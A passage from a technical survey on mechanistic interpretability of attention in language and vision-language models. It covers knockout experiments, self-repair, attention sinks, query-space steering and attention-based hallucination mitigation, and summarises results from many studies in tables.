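When they applied this to all attention from some middle or late layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, to between 64 and 69%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 50.5% to 67.8%. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because Zhou and colleagues report results for whichever starting layer worked best for each model on the same prompts. But accuracy on prompts without negation stayed close to its original level, so the edit didn't simply make the models favour the other answer. Skipping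 the late layers entirely helped less, with accuracies of 54 to 62%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negation, while switching it off around layer 17 raised accuracy. The model was using its attention in both places, but around layer 17 it was promoting words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt negated it. A head can therefore affect an answer even if removing it improves performance.

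### Self-repair

On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small did almost as well without its three name movers because other heads began copying the right name to the output, which they don't normally do. Wang and colleagues call these heads backup name movers. Someone looking only at the model's answers would have concluded that the three heads that write the name in an ordinary run hardly mattered.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output contributes to the score of the model's top answer, which they calculated by converting that output straight into next-token scores. Its total effect is how much the answer's score falls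 when they replace the layer's output and let everything after it respond. They took the replacements from the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts.

If later layers relied on a removed layer's output, the total effect of removing it should be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the answer's score more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. The compensation was only partial, so removing a layer still lowered the answer's score on average.

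The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so its ability to compensate didn't come from training with parts missing. Some self-repair may come from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before a model computes its next-token scores, it divides the final vector by a measure of that vector's size. Removing a large contribution can shrink the vector, so the remaining contributions have more effect on the scores after the division. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of the self-repair to this rescaling.

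If removing a head changes nothing, the model may not have been using it, another head may have been sending the same information, or later layers may have compensated for its loss. Comparing the direct and total effects helps distinguish these cases. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, the head was contributing and something compensated for its removal. Freezing the later components at their original values, as path patching does, prevents them from compensating. Neither method helps much with a head that works only by influencing later heads, because its direct effect is already small.

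### Blocking a few heads or all of them

*Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) shows how a null result for a few heads can mislead. Liu and Liu tested whether a model that reads a company's filing takes a risk disclosure into account when deciding whether to sell the shares. For each of 12 American companies, they wrote a one-paragraph disclosure, for example about a settlement payment. They then compared the model's judgment when the filing included this paragraph with its judgment when neutral text of the same length replaced it.

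In a 2,000-token filing, the disclosure raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens the effect was indistinguishable from noise, although the model could still retrieve the facts for all 12 companies at 128,000 tokens when Liu and Liu asked for them directly. A model's ability to find a fact in the prompt is therefore poor evidence that it uses the fact in a decision.

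Liu and Liu then investigated how the disclosure influenced the judgment in the short filings, where the effect was still present. They selected the heads that attended much more to the disclosure than to the neutral text when the model made its decision. The table shows how the model's decision score changed when they blocked these heads and others. The disclosure raised the score by about 0.22, so blocking heads that carry its influence should lower the score, giving a negative number.

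| Heads blocked | Text they could not attend to | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | Disclosure | +0.040 | −0.022 to +0.134 |
| Random heads | Disclosure | +0.029 | −0.033 to +0.129 |
| Selected heads | A different passage | +0.049 | −0.049 to +0.175 |
| All heads | Disclosure | −0.092 | −0.145 to −0.046 |
| All heads | Neutral text in the same place | +0.007 | −0.013 to +0.029 |
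| All heads | A different passage | −0.039 | −0.982 to +0.888 |

Blocking the selected heads reduced the disclosure's effect no more than blocking random heads or the wrong passage did, and the interval rules out a loss of more than about a tenth. But blocking every head removed 44 to 48% of the effect, after Liu and Liu subtracted the result for neutral text. The subtraction matters because their edit rescales the remaining weights, so blocking any passage also increases attention to the rest of the filing. The results in the last row varied so much between companies that Liu and Liu treat it as a failed control and don't rely on it.

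They conclude that the selected heads are individually redundant. But they blocked these heads as a group, so another explanation is that a head's attention to the disclosure is a poor predictor of whether that head carries the information to the decision.

Even blocking all attention left about half of the disclosure's effect. The model also has linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary. When Liu and Liu replaced this summary with one from the neutral version of the filing, about two-thirds of the effect disappeared, although the other layers could still attend to the disclosure. The two reductions add up to more than 100% because each route feeds the other. In a model like this, even if blocking attention changed nothing, the information could still have travelled in the summary.

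### Knockouts that prevent mistakes

Some of the best evidence from knockouts comes from cases where nearby connections make no difference. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions without generating text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token in front of them. The description is supposed to determine the answer. To test this, they moved each name onto another option's description. Their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name on 66.9% of 320 sampled questions.

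When they blocked each marker's attention to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, that figure fell to 16.2%. On two types of question that they hadn't used to choose the layers, it fell from 75.0% to 19.4%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the other options or the text had no effect, and blocking their attention to the descriptions made the model follow the names more. With the original names restored, accuracy was 90.0% when the markers' attention to the names was blocked and 90.3% when it wasn't, so the block hadn't damaged the model in general.

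The attention from markers to names clearly mattered, but it let the model bypass the rule it was supposed to apply. So even a well-controlled knockout can show that behaviour depends on a connection without showing that the connection is part of reasoning in the sense the museum onlooker means.

No single head was responsible for the shortcut. Removing the most important one reduced it by only 8.8 percentage points, so someone testing heads one at a time might have dismissed them all. The average attention from markers to names predicted fairly well which layers mattered (rank correlation 0.73) but not which heads did (0.01). Khan and colleagues had expected the model to read the names in the first third of the network, and 9 of the 12 predictions they could score were wrong.

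They also trained a version of Laya on questions with altered or mismatched names, and it followed the name on only 11.2% of the sample. In this version and another trained the same way, blocking the markers' attention to the descriptions brought the figure back to between 56 and 58%. The training had therefore not removed the shortcut. The models could still use the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

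Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, used knockouts to repair answers. They asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL questions about one image while showing it five irrelevant ones. Of the questions the model had answered correctly without the extra images, it got 4,118 right and 2,323 wrong with them. Telling it which image to use recovered only 18% of the lost accuracy. Huynh and colleagues then blocked different connections in layers 9 to 17.

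| Connection blocked | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| All attention to the irrelevant images | 56% | 5% |
| Attention from text to the irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| Attention from the final position to the irrelevant images | 3% | 2% |
| Attention from images to everything before them | 10% | 57% |

Most of the interference seems to reach the final position through the question's text tokens, which take in information from the irrelevant images. A researcher who blocked only the final position's attention to the images would have found almost no effect and might have wrongly concluded that attention didn't cause the interference.

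The last row shows the opposite danger. This knockout broke more than half of the answers that had been right, but it also cut each image off from all the text and images before it. The damage shows that the model needs some of what the knockout removed, but not which part or whether the model used it for anything resembling reasoning.

Correcting a wrong answer is stronger evidence than making a correct one wrong, because general damage to a model rarely produces correct answers. In this case, the correction shows how irrelevant images cause errors, but not how the model gets the answer from the relevant image.

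### Which scores find the heads a model needs

If information from images reaches the answer through the question's tokens, a search for important heads should look at those tokens. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested this in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* Researchers often identify "visual heads" by ranking heads by how much attention they give to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag computed this ranking in 12 ways in Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked about either the position of a panel in a strip or a named object ("Find the truck"), used either comics or photographs, and measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the question's tokens, or the tokens of the model's answer. From each ranking they took the top 100 heads, about 9% of the model's total.

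To test whether the model needs a set of attention heads, the researchers blocked those heads from attending to the image while the model chose one of four labels for a new photograph. The score is how far the probability of the right label fell, minus the fall for a photograph that matched none of the labels. A score of 0.1 means a net loss of 10 percentage points.

| Attention measured from | Kind of question | Heads found with comics | Heads found with photographs |
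|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Panel position | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Last prompt token | Named object | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Answer tokens | Panel position | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Answer tokens | Named object | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Question tokens | Panel position | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Question tokens | Named object | 0.116 | 0.126 |

They compared each set with at least 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. All four sets found from the question's tokens scored higher than every random set, and none of the sets found from the last token did. The two best sets, in the bottom row, each also beat 250 random sets, and only their results remained significant after a correction for testing 12 sets.

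Further controls rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. Blocking the 100 heads that attended most to images in general gave a score of −0.002. Random sets of heads matched for both layer and attention to images didn't account for the effect either. Blocking whole layers, or random sets of 200 or 400 heads, gave at most 0.025, so general damage can't explain a score of 0.126.

Kadir and Sonntag also took the best set found with photographs and blocked it only at particular positions. Blocking it at the last position had no effect, but blocking it at the question and the answer options gave 0.140, about as much as blocking it everywhere. This fits Huynh and colleagues' finding that images influence the answer mainly through the text.

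The pattern has exceptions. In a second test, which hid either the relevant image in a grid or another one, the model also clearly needed the heads found from its answer tokens. In Qwen3.5-9B, a set of heads found from the last prompt token scored 0.223, about as high as the sets found in other ways.

The same study gives a reason not to treat steering as a substitute for removal. Kadir and Sonntag made each set of heads attend to the image with the right answer or to one with a wrong answer, using a very strong bias of 10,000, the default in the code of an earlier steering study of visual heads. None of the 12 sets, including the heads that the model needed most, changed the model's answer better than its random sets did. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so the earlier study's comparison with a single random set could have made almost any set look special or useless.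 But a pilot with weaker steering suggested that some of the selected sets do stand out from random ones.

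## Whether effects depend on where a head attends or on what it copies

An attention knockout stops a head from copying information from a sentence and also shifts its attention elsewhere, so either could cause a change in the answer. Steering attention relies on changing where heads attend, so if an effect depends mainly on what they copy, a different kind of edit would work better.

### Holding one part fixed

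A researcher can test whether content matters by changing the values that a head's attention weights multiply while keeping the weights fixed, and whether the attention pattern matters by changing only the weights.

In the museum example, the content test could replace a head's values with those from a prompt in which the museum closes on Tuesdays, while keeping its attention weights fixed. If the answer changed to yes, the model would be using what the head copies from the rule. The pattern test could take the head's attention weights from a prompt with the same premises but a different final question, such as whether Ana has to pay. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the premises have the same values in both prompts, and the head already combines those values with these weights in the second prompt.

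The effects of changing attention weights and changing token values don't necessarily add. In the earlier worked example, moving attention to the third token cut the head's output from 0.820 to 0.155. Changing that token's value from −1 to 1 instead raises the output to 1. Making both changes also gives 1, so moving attention has no effect once the value has changed. A researcher who tested the new weights with only one set of values could conclude that the attention pattern is decisive or that it is irrelevant, depending on which values they used.

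### Two kinds of attention sink

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, ran both tests on attention sinks. They suspected that sinks which look identical in an attention plot can have different functions. Some let a head switch off, as in the earlier apostrophe example. Others hold a vector that the head copies to every position.

They built a small task for each job. In one, a single attention head processed sequences of 32 random vectors. For some vectors the correct output was the vector itself, so the head had to add nothing. For the rest the correct output was zero, so the head had to cancel the vector. The model could also use an extra token as a sink, and it learned to give this token 99.3% of its attention when the head had to add nothing and 1.2% when the head had to cancel the vector. The vector the head copied from the sink was about 1/125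 as long as those it copied from ordinary tokens.

The table shows the effects of editing the trained model. The last two columns give the typical size of the change in the output.

| Edit | Error on the task | Change where the head should add nothing | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
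| Remove attention to the sink and rescale the rest | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

The model relied on the head's attention to the sink but not on the sink's content. Without the sink, the head had to spread its attention over ordinary tokens and copy information the task didn't require. A researcher who ran only the last edit, an ordinary attention knockout, would have found that the model needed this attention and might have concluded that the sink held useful information.

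For the other job, Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model to pick out one vector in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it, the message, to every position. Both layers learned to give the chosen vector more than 90% of their attention. The next table compares the layers. Its last two columns measure the error against the message from a different sequence, so a low number means that the edit delivered that message.

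| Edit to the chosen vector | Layer 1: error | Layer 2: error | Layer 1: error against the other message | Layer 2: error against the other message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.048 | 1.914 | 1.914 |
| Set its value to zero | 4.365 | 3.073 | 6.885 | 3.150 |
| Use the chosen vector's value from the other sequence | 0.102 | 1.949 | 1.868 | 0.230 |
| Use an ordinary value from the other sequence | 0.255 | 2.013 | 1.888 | 2.123 |
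| Remove attention to it and rescale the rest | 0.589 | 2.269 | 2.540 | 2.332 |

The model needs the attention in both layers, but only layer 2 copies the content that ends up in the output. Swapping in the value from another sequence had little effect in layer 1, even though setting the value to zero did more damage there than in layer 2. In layer 2, the swap made the model send the other sequence's message to every position. Using the ordinary value disrupted layer 2 just as much without producing that message.

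Fesser and colleagues then applied the tests to large pretrained vision transformers. When sinks had very small values, zeroing those values changed little but removing the attention to the sinks changed a lot, as with the extra token in the toy task. When sinks had values of ordinary size, both edits substantially changed the model's final representations. But replacing such a sink's value with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from another image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary token's value. These heads seem to copy nearly the same vector whatever the image shows.

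Attention steering could therefore change an answer by switching on a head that was adding nothing, or by removing a near-constant vector that later layers depend on. But Fesser and colleagues tested image models and measured changes in representations rather than answers, so language models may not show the same mix of the two. The mix can also depend on the architecture. When they trained a vision model with a gate that can shut off attention output, the number of sinks with ordinary-sized values rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

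### Steering with and without attention

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that freezing all attention scores reduced the effect of a residual-stream steering vector by only about 9%. Such a vector also acts through values and MLPs, so it can influence the output even if no head changes where it attends.

Query-space steering is the opposite case. It adds the steering vector r, at strength λ, only to a head's queries, which shifts each logit by λ(r · kⱼ) / √d. As Luo and colleagues point out, only the differences between these shifts matter. Compared with another position m, position j gains

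λ r · (kⱼ − kₘ) / √d

Suppose d is 64, λ is 4, and r · k is 6 for one token and 2 for another. Their logits rise by 3 and 1, a difference of 2, so the first token's weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to the second's. If r · k were 6 for both, both logits would rise by 3 and the ratio between their weights would stay the same. The steering vector can therefore shift attention between tokens only if their keys differ along its direction.

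Luo and colleagues asked which of these movements produce the intended behaviour and which damage the model's other abilities. They began by removing from r the directions in which keys vary most. It follows from the algebra that removing every direction in which keys vary would eliminate the steering effect. But removing directions that account for just 20% of the variation largely eliminated it, and performance on unrelated tasks recovered.

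They then tried a narrower restriction, which they call key-orthogonal projection. It is based on each head's focus set, the few tokens that normally hold 80% of the head's attention. For each head, they found the main directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ from the keys of all other tokens. They removed those directions from the vector r in the 20% of heads where r was most likely to shift attention out of the focus set. The vector could still move attention within the focus set or among the tokens outside it.

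The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored power-seeking from 1 to 4, and the other columns are percentages.

| | Power-seeking | Truthfulness | Science questions | Common sense | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Query-space steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| With key-orthogonal projection | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

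The first two score columns measure behaviours the researchers were trying to increase, and the last three measure collateral damage. Luo and colleagues report that the projection kept more than 95% of the steering effect across their benchmarks and cut the damage by a factor of five to seven.

Projection also shortens the steering vector, so the improvement might have come from weaker steering. To check, they shrank the original vectors in the same heads to the same lengths without changing their direction. The shrunken vectors gave almost the same truthfulness as the projected ones (64.5% compared with 64.1%), but much lower average accuracy on common sense and maths (36.4% compared with 62.6%), so the direction of the edit clearly mattered.

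They also split the steering vector into the part the projection keeps and the part it removes, and applied each separately to the most affected heads. The kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its damage. The removed part produced about 20% of the gain and 63% of the damage. When they scaled the removed part up to the length of the kept part, it raised truthfulness nearly as much, but accuracy on the other tasks fell to 28.2%, from 72.9% without steering. So attention shifts out of the focus set can also steer the model, but they do much more damage to its accuracy on other tasks.

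This helps with the case in which a steered model claimed that a maths problem didn't state the price of a pizza. At a fixed steering strength, the model wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11 of 100 maths problems, and the projection reduced this to 1. The model's power-seeking score barely changed, from 2.50 to 2.43. Because the edit acts on each head only through attention, this is good evidence that changes in attention caused most of these errors. It's less clear that tokens leaving the focus set were responsible, since the removed directions may also have shifted attention within that set.

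Query-space steering can act only through attention scores, so freezing them all would necessarily remove its entire effect. These results therefore don't show that steering in general works by moving attention. Freezing the scores removes only a little of a residual-stream vector's effect, which is compatible with the total loss here because the two edits enter the model in different places. Luo and colleagues also don't know exactly which attention changes produce the behaviour they want. They suspect that the steering mostly redistributes attention among focus tokens, but they haven't ruled out shifts among the other tokens or the remaining movement between the two groups.

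### Explaining the pattern itself

Some methods hold attention fixed by design. An attribution graph traces how a model reached an answer through its features, which are directions in its internal vectors that each tend to represent a recognisable concept. An edge in the graph shows how much one feature contributes to another. Kamath and colleagues explain that freezing the attention patterns keeps the contributions carried by attention simple. When the attention weights are fixed, doubling a feature at one position doubles what a head passes on from it. If the weights could also change, doubling the feature might change where the head attends, and a single number could no longer describe the edge.

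An attribution graph that traces what heads copy, but not why they attend where they do, sometimes misses the whole explanation. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The original graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. But the heads could have copied A or C in the same way, so the graph didn't show how the model chose B.

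To fill this gap, they break each attention logit down into pairs of features. If the residual stream at position i is a sum of features f, and the one at position j is a sum of features g, then

sᵢⱼ = Σ (f Wq) · (g Wk) / √d

where Wq and Wk are the head's query and key matrices and the sum runs over every pair. Some extra terms cover whatever the features fail to capture. In the question about the war, the important heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening that feature in the keys for option B, and adding it to those for A or C, changed which answer the model predicted.

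Another experiment by Kamath and colleagues tests the attention pattern almost in isolation. The prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". At the token "Sally", they weakened the feature for names of aunts and uncles, but only where selected heads compute their attention scores. The heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

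The attention pattern also mattered in the earlier banana experiment. The two answers differed because the colour determined which group of heads attended. A graph with frozen attention would have missed this. The features that heads copied from "banana" were fairly generic for both colours, and their differences didn't explain the answers.

But these feature pairs explain only a token's logit, while its share of attention also depends on the other tokens' logits. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the competing tokens by hand but had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

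Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the causes of an attention pattern without first training a dictionary of features. They start from a head's combined query–key matrix, WqWkᵀ, and use a standard decomposition to split it into pairs of directions. A logit is then a sum with one term for each pair:

sᵢⱼ = Σₙ (xᵢ · uₙ) σₙ (wₙ · xⱼ) / √d

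Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, uₙ and wₙ are the paired directions, and σₙ is the strength of the pair. Each pair is a possible channel through which an earlier component can change where the head attends, by writing along one of the two directions.

The original method estimated each component's influence with a linear approximation to attention. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use the softmax itself, which accounts for competition between tokens. They treat what each earlier component writes in each direction as a separate signal and estimate how much it contributes to a chosen attention weight. They then remove the signals with the largest contributions, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold. They repeat this backwards through the model, starting from components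 that directly affect the answer.

On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, this reduced the average traced circuit from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. Many of the original connections were apparently not needed to explain where heads attended. Another language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a judge checked whether the description fitted contexts with a strong signal better than random contexts. About 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

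The traces suggest that different signals can direct the same head's attention. When Franco and colleagues gave models the Mary-and-John task in several languages, the models reused many of the same heads, but the signals directing those heads were often specific to one language. In GPT-2, the signals also depended on the order of the names. Two attention plots could therefore look alike even though different information produced them.

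These methods use values from a single run to calculate how an attention weight would change if certain signals were missing. They don't rerun the model to see whether other heads would compensate. In a separate test, Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals from the Mary-and-John circuits, and this often affected the model's performance. That links the causes of attention to the answer, but for a simple task that mostly requires choosing the right name to copy.

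### A change in behaviour with similar attention maps

Behaviour can also change when attention maps barely do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, studied models that take camera images and a written instruction and control a robot. They noticed that hiding the object the robot was supposed to handle had less effect on the model's internal vectors in late layers than in middle ones. To carry more information about the object through to the end, they replaced each late layer's update to the residual stream, Δₖ, with a running average:

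mₖ = β·mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β)·Δₖ

The layer then adds mₖ to the residual stream. The method raises β when the robot is moving steadily, so that more of the earlier updates carry over, and lowers it when the motion changes abruptly.

Averaged over four combinations of model and benchmark, the robot's success rate rose by 4.0 percentage points. For the model π0.5, the average across five groups of tasks rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Most of this gain came from tasks with altered goals, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%, while three of the other groups got slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues also tested a method that uses attention to identify distracting parts of the image and removes them, which raised the average across the same four combinations by only about 0.6 points.

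With the edit, hiding the target object changed the vector in layer 18 of π0.5 by 8.7% of its length, up from 5.6% without the edit. Hiding a background area of similar size, or the same number of scattered pixels, had less effect. The edit also made the predicted movements more sensitive to the object's pixels. Yet the attention maps from the robot's actions to the image looked much the same as before, and the share of attention on the object stayed close to its original level in every layer.

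An attention plot would not have shown most of what changed here. Attention may still have played a part, because a small shift in weight can matter if the tokens involved have very different values. Zhao and colleagues also compared only attention to the image, and their edit can change both the values that late layers copy and the queries that direct their attention. Running the edited model with all its attention weights frozen as they were before the edit would separate these effects. If the robot still succeeded as often, the improvement would have come from what the late layers copied and computed, not from changes in where they attended.

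## Whether steering moves attention in the way its designers describe

Designers of steering methods usually explain how their edit moves attention, for example from a distraction to the relevant text or image. The edit can change behaviour as intended even if this explanation is wrong. Extra attention to one part of the input has to come from other parts, and a score for the final answer doesn't show which ones.

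### Where the extra attention comes from

Das checked whether attention moves as claimed under the edit that makes audio models describe a chosen speaker. The edit adds a constant B to that speaker's attention logits and subtracts B from the other five speakers', but doesn't change the logits of the written prompt or the attention sink. The natural description is that attention moves from the other five speakers to the chosen one.

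In Ultravox, one of the three models, Das measured which tokens lost attention across 12,000 combinations of head, recording and chosen speaker. At B = 2, the designers' description is accurate, because 82% of the attention that the chosen speaker gained came from the other speakers. But steering reaches its full effect at about B = 5, where the model describes the chosen speaker on 98.7% of trials. At that strength, only 17% of the gain came from the other speakers, while 42% came from the prompt and 41% from the sink. At B = 10,000, the share from the other speakers fell to 7%.

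The algebra of the softmax explains this shift. Suppose a head gives 0.02 of its attention to the chosen speaker, 0.10 to the other five speakers combined, and 0.88 to the prompt and the sink.

| | Chosen speaker | Other five speakers | Prompt and sink | Share of the gain from other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.880 | |
| B = 2 | 0.142 | 0.013 | 0.845 | 71% |
| B = 5 | 0.771 | 0.000 | 0.229 | 13% |

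The other speakers receive only 0.10 of the attention, so any gain beyond that must come from the prompt and the sink, even though the edit doesn't change their logits.

Das warns against concluding that these heads normally suppress the sink rather than track speakers. Das chose them by how their attention followed the question in the unedited model, so they were already tracking speakers before the edit. The edit is therefore less precise than its accuracy suggests. At B = 5, about 76% of the combinations lost at least a tenth of the attention in the head's focus set, compared with 55% for a random set of heads from the same layers.

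Das suggests biasing only the sink to see how much of the steering remains, which would settle what the edit is doing, but didn't run the experiment. The reverse experiment would also help. It would move attention among the speakers while holding fixed the shares that go to the prompt and the sink. If accuracy stayed near 99%, the shift among speakers would be the part of the edit that matters, as the natural description implies.

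"Audio heads" would also be a misleading name for the heads themselves, because they seem to follow whichever labelled segment the question is about, in speech or in writing. Das gave three text-only language models six written passages and ranked the models' heads using questions about one passage at a time. Ultravox and SALMONN, another audio model, were built on two of these models, and the third was a relative of Qwen2-Audio's language model. Steering the heads in the same positions in the audio models worked on 80.8 to 95.0% of trials, even though the heads had been chosen using only text. Steering single random sets of heads from similar layers worked on 12.5 to 45.0%.

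Between 66 and 74 of the 100 heads found with audio also appeared in the set found with text, and steering only these shared heads worked on 77.5 to 97.5% of trials. Random subsets of the same size from the same 100 averaged 86.4 to 93.6%, so steering about two-thirds of the heads is enough, and which ones hardly seems to matter.

### Choosing heads and choosing controls

Das looked for heads by asking about each of the six speakers in turn and recording how much attention each head gave to each segment from the last token of the prompt. An established score, which Das calls mass, is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the speaker being asked about. Das prefers a score called selectivity, which divides that share by the head's total attention to all six speakers before averaging.

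Mass and selectivity can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose one head gives 10% of its attention to each of six speakers, whatever the user asks. Its mass is 0.10 and its selectivity is one-sixth. A second head's attention depends on the question, with 2% going to the speaker the user asks about and 0.1% to each of the others. Its mass is only 0.02, but its selectivity is 0.8.

| Model | Heads in both top hundreds | Steering with selective heads | Steering with high-mass heads |
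|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% |

In Ultravox, steering the high-mass heads produced descriptions that matched none of the speakers on 69.7% of trials, compared with 40.0% with no edit. Steering these heads seems to disrupt the model more than redirect it. However, they sit about 17 layers earlier on average than the selective heads, and Das had no random control at that depth, so the failure could come from editing early layers rather than from how the score chooses heads.

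Das's random controls varied widely. In Ultravox, 29 of the 100 selective heads didn't appear in the set found with text, and steering these 29 worked on 38.3% of trials. Das compared them with five random sets of 29 heads, each matched to the selective heads in the number per layer. Steering the random sets worked on 65.0%, 0.8%, 15.8%, 32.5% and 38.3% of trials. As with Kadir and Sonntag's visual heads, a comparison with a single random set could have made the selective heads look either better or worse than random ones.

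Random sets gave more stable results in Qwen2-Audio, where five sets of 34 heads all scored between 13.3 and 15.8%. But a researcher has to draw several sets to find out how much they vary. The usual confidence interval doesn't show this, because it reflects variation between test questions, and most of the uncertainty here comes from which heads were drawn. Das's main result for Ultravox still holds, since ten random sets of 100 heads scored between 0.7 and 66.3%, all well below 99.0%.

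### Sharp attention at random locations

An edit may send attention where its designer intended but work for a different reason. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Visual Memory*, using vision-language models that write "latent tokens" before answering. These tokens are vectors rather than words, placed between a start marker and an end marker. Designers often describe them as a visual memory that holds details of the image.

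The tests gave that description little support, since replacing the vectors with zeros, noise or fixed values changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Guo and colleagues then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly only with latent tokens. For two of the three training methods, the model still answered most of these questions correctly when they kept the markers and removed the vectors between them. With the same two methods, the model's attention to the image was more concentrated while it wrote latent tokens than while it answered. This suggested that the latent tokens might instead help by focusing attention on the right part of the image.

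They tested this on questions about small details in photographs, which a model had answered correctly with latent tokens but wrongly without them. They removed the latent tokens and edited the model's attention as it answered, so that it had the same pattern over the image as when the model wrote those tokens. They kept the total attention to the image fixed, so the edit couldn't work by taking attention from the prompt or a sink, as Das's did. For comparison, they also tried an equally concentrated pattern at random locations and a pattern centred on the correct part of the image. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each edit corrected.

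| Model | Questions | Model's own pattern | Random locations | Correct location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, supervised training | 45 | 47% | 42% | 60% |
| MVH, after reinforcement learning | 18 | 39% | 33% | 56% |
| ILVR, first training stage | 78 | 36% | 33% | 49% |

The model's own pattern beat random locations by only 3 to 6 points, and all three differences could be due to chance. Without the random control, recovering up to 47% of the answers would have looked like good evidence that the model had been attending to the right place. Guo and colleagues point out that the two patterns may still differ, since the samples are small. For the 78 questions, the interval runs from 5 points in favour of random locations to 11 points in favour of the model's own pattern.

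It's also unclear how much concentrated attention helps. The researchers selected only questions that the unedited model had got wrong, so its score is zero. Any disturbance that made the model choose again would therefore correct some answers, and random guessing among four options would correct about a quarter. The scores for random locations aren't far above that. Testing an edit that disturbs attention just as much without concentrating it would show whether concentration matters.

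### Visual hallucination

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in an image. Many researchers blame too little attention to the image. They cite evidence that hallucinated words tend to come with low image attention and that raising that attention reduces hallucination.

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, report a clear correlation between low attention to the image and hallucinated objects. They sorted about 3,000 object mentions from 500 LLaVA-1.5-7B captions into nine groups by the average attention logit from the word to the image. In the lowest group, about 28% of the objects were hallucinated, compared with 9 to 12% in the groups with more attention.

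A word's position in the caption could explain some of the link between low attention to the image and hallucination. Jana and colleagues note that attention to the image weakens as a caption gets longer. Later words may also be less reliable for a separate reason, for instance because the model has already named the obvious objects. The two would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

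Their method, BRACS, intervenes when the average image logit h falls below a threshold τ. It adds the smallest vector to the residual stream that brings h back up to the threshold:

θ = (τ − h)·g / ‖g‖²

Here g is the direction in which h rises fastest. With ordinary decoding, BRACS reduced the share of captions containing a hallucinated object from 47.8% to 40.0%.

This edit doesn't guarantee that the image receives a larger share of attention, because adding θ can also raise the logits of text tokens. The edit also changes much more than attention. When Jana and colleagues applied the correction only to the query, which changes only where the current word attends, the share of captions with hallucinations fell by 1.8 points, compared with 7.8 for the full edit. Most of the improvement therefore depends on something besides making the current word attend more to the image. They argue that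 the full edit works better because later words read keys and values that match the corrected state, which may be right.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, set out an explicit causal model to justify their method, Owl. It has two pathways:

Image and visual priors → attention to the image → output

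Text and language priors → attention to text → output

The priors are expectations from training, such as expecting a fork next to a plate. Yu and colleagues assume, without testing it, that these priors can influence the output only through attention. If so, correcting attention would remove their influence. But expectations about which objects go together could also come from the MLP layers, or from the values that attention heads copy. An attention edit might then reduce hallucinations by compensating for a cause outside the attention weights.

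Owl compares the average attention weight on image tokens with the average on text tokens. Yu and colleagues found that this ratio tends to be low for hallucinated words. For each word, Owl then runs the model with more attention to the image and less to text (giving probabilities p₁), and again with the opposite change (giving p₂). It scores each possible next word by

(1 + λ) log p₁ − λ log p₂

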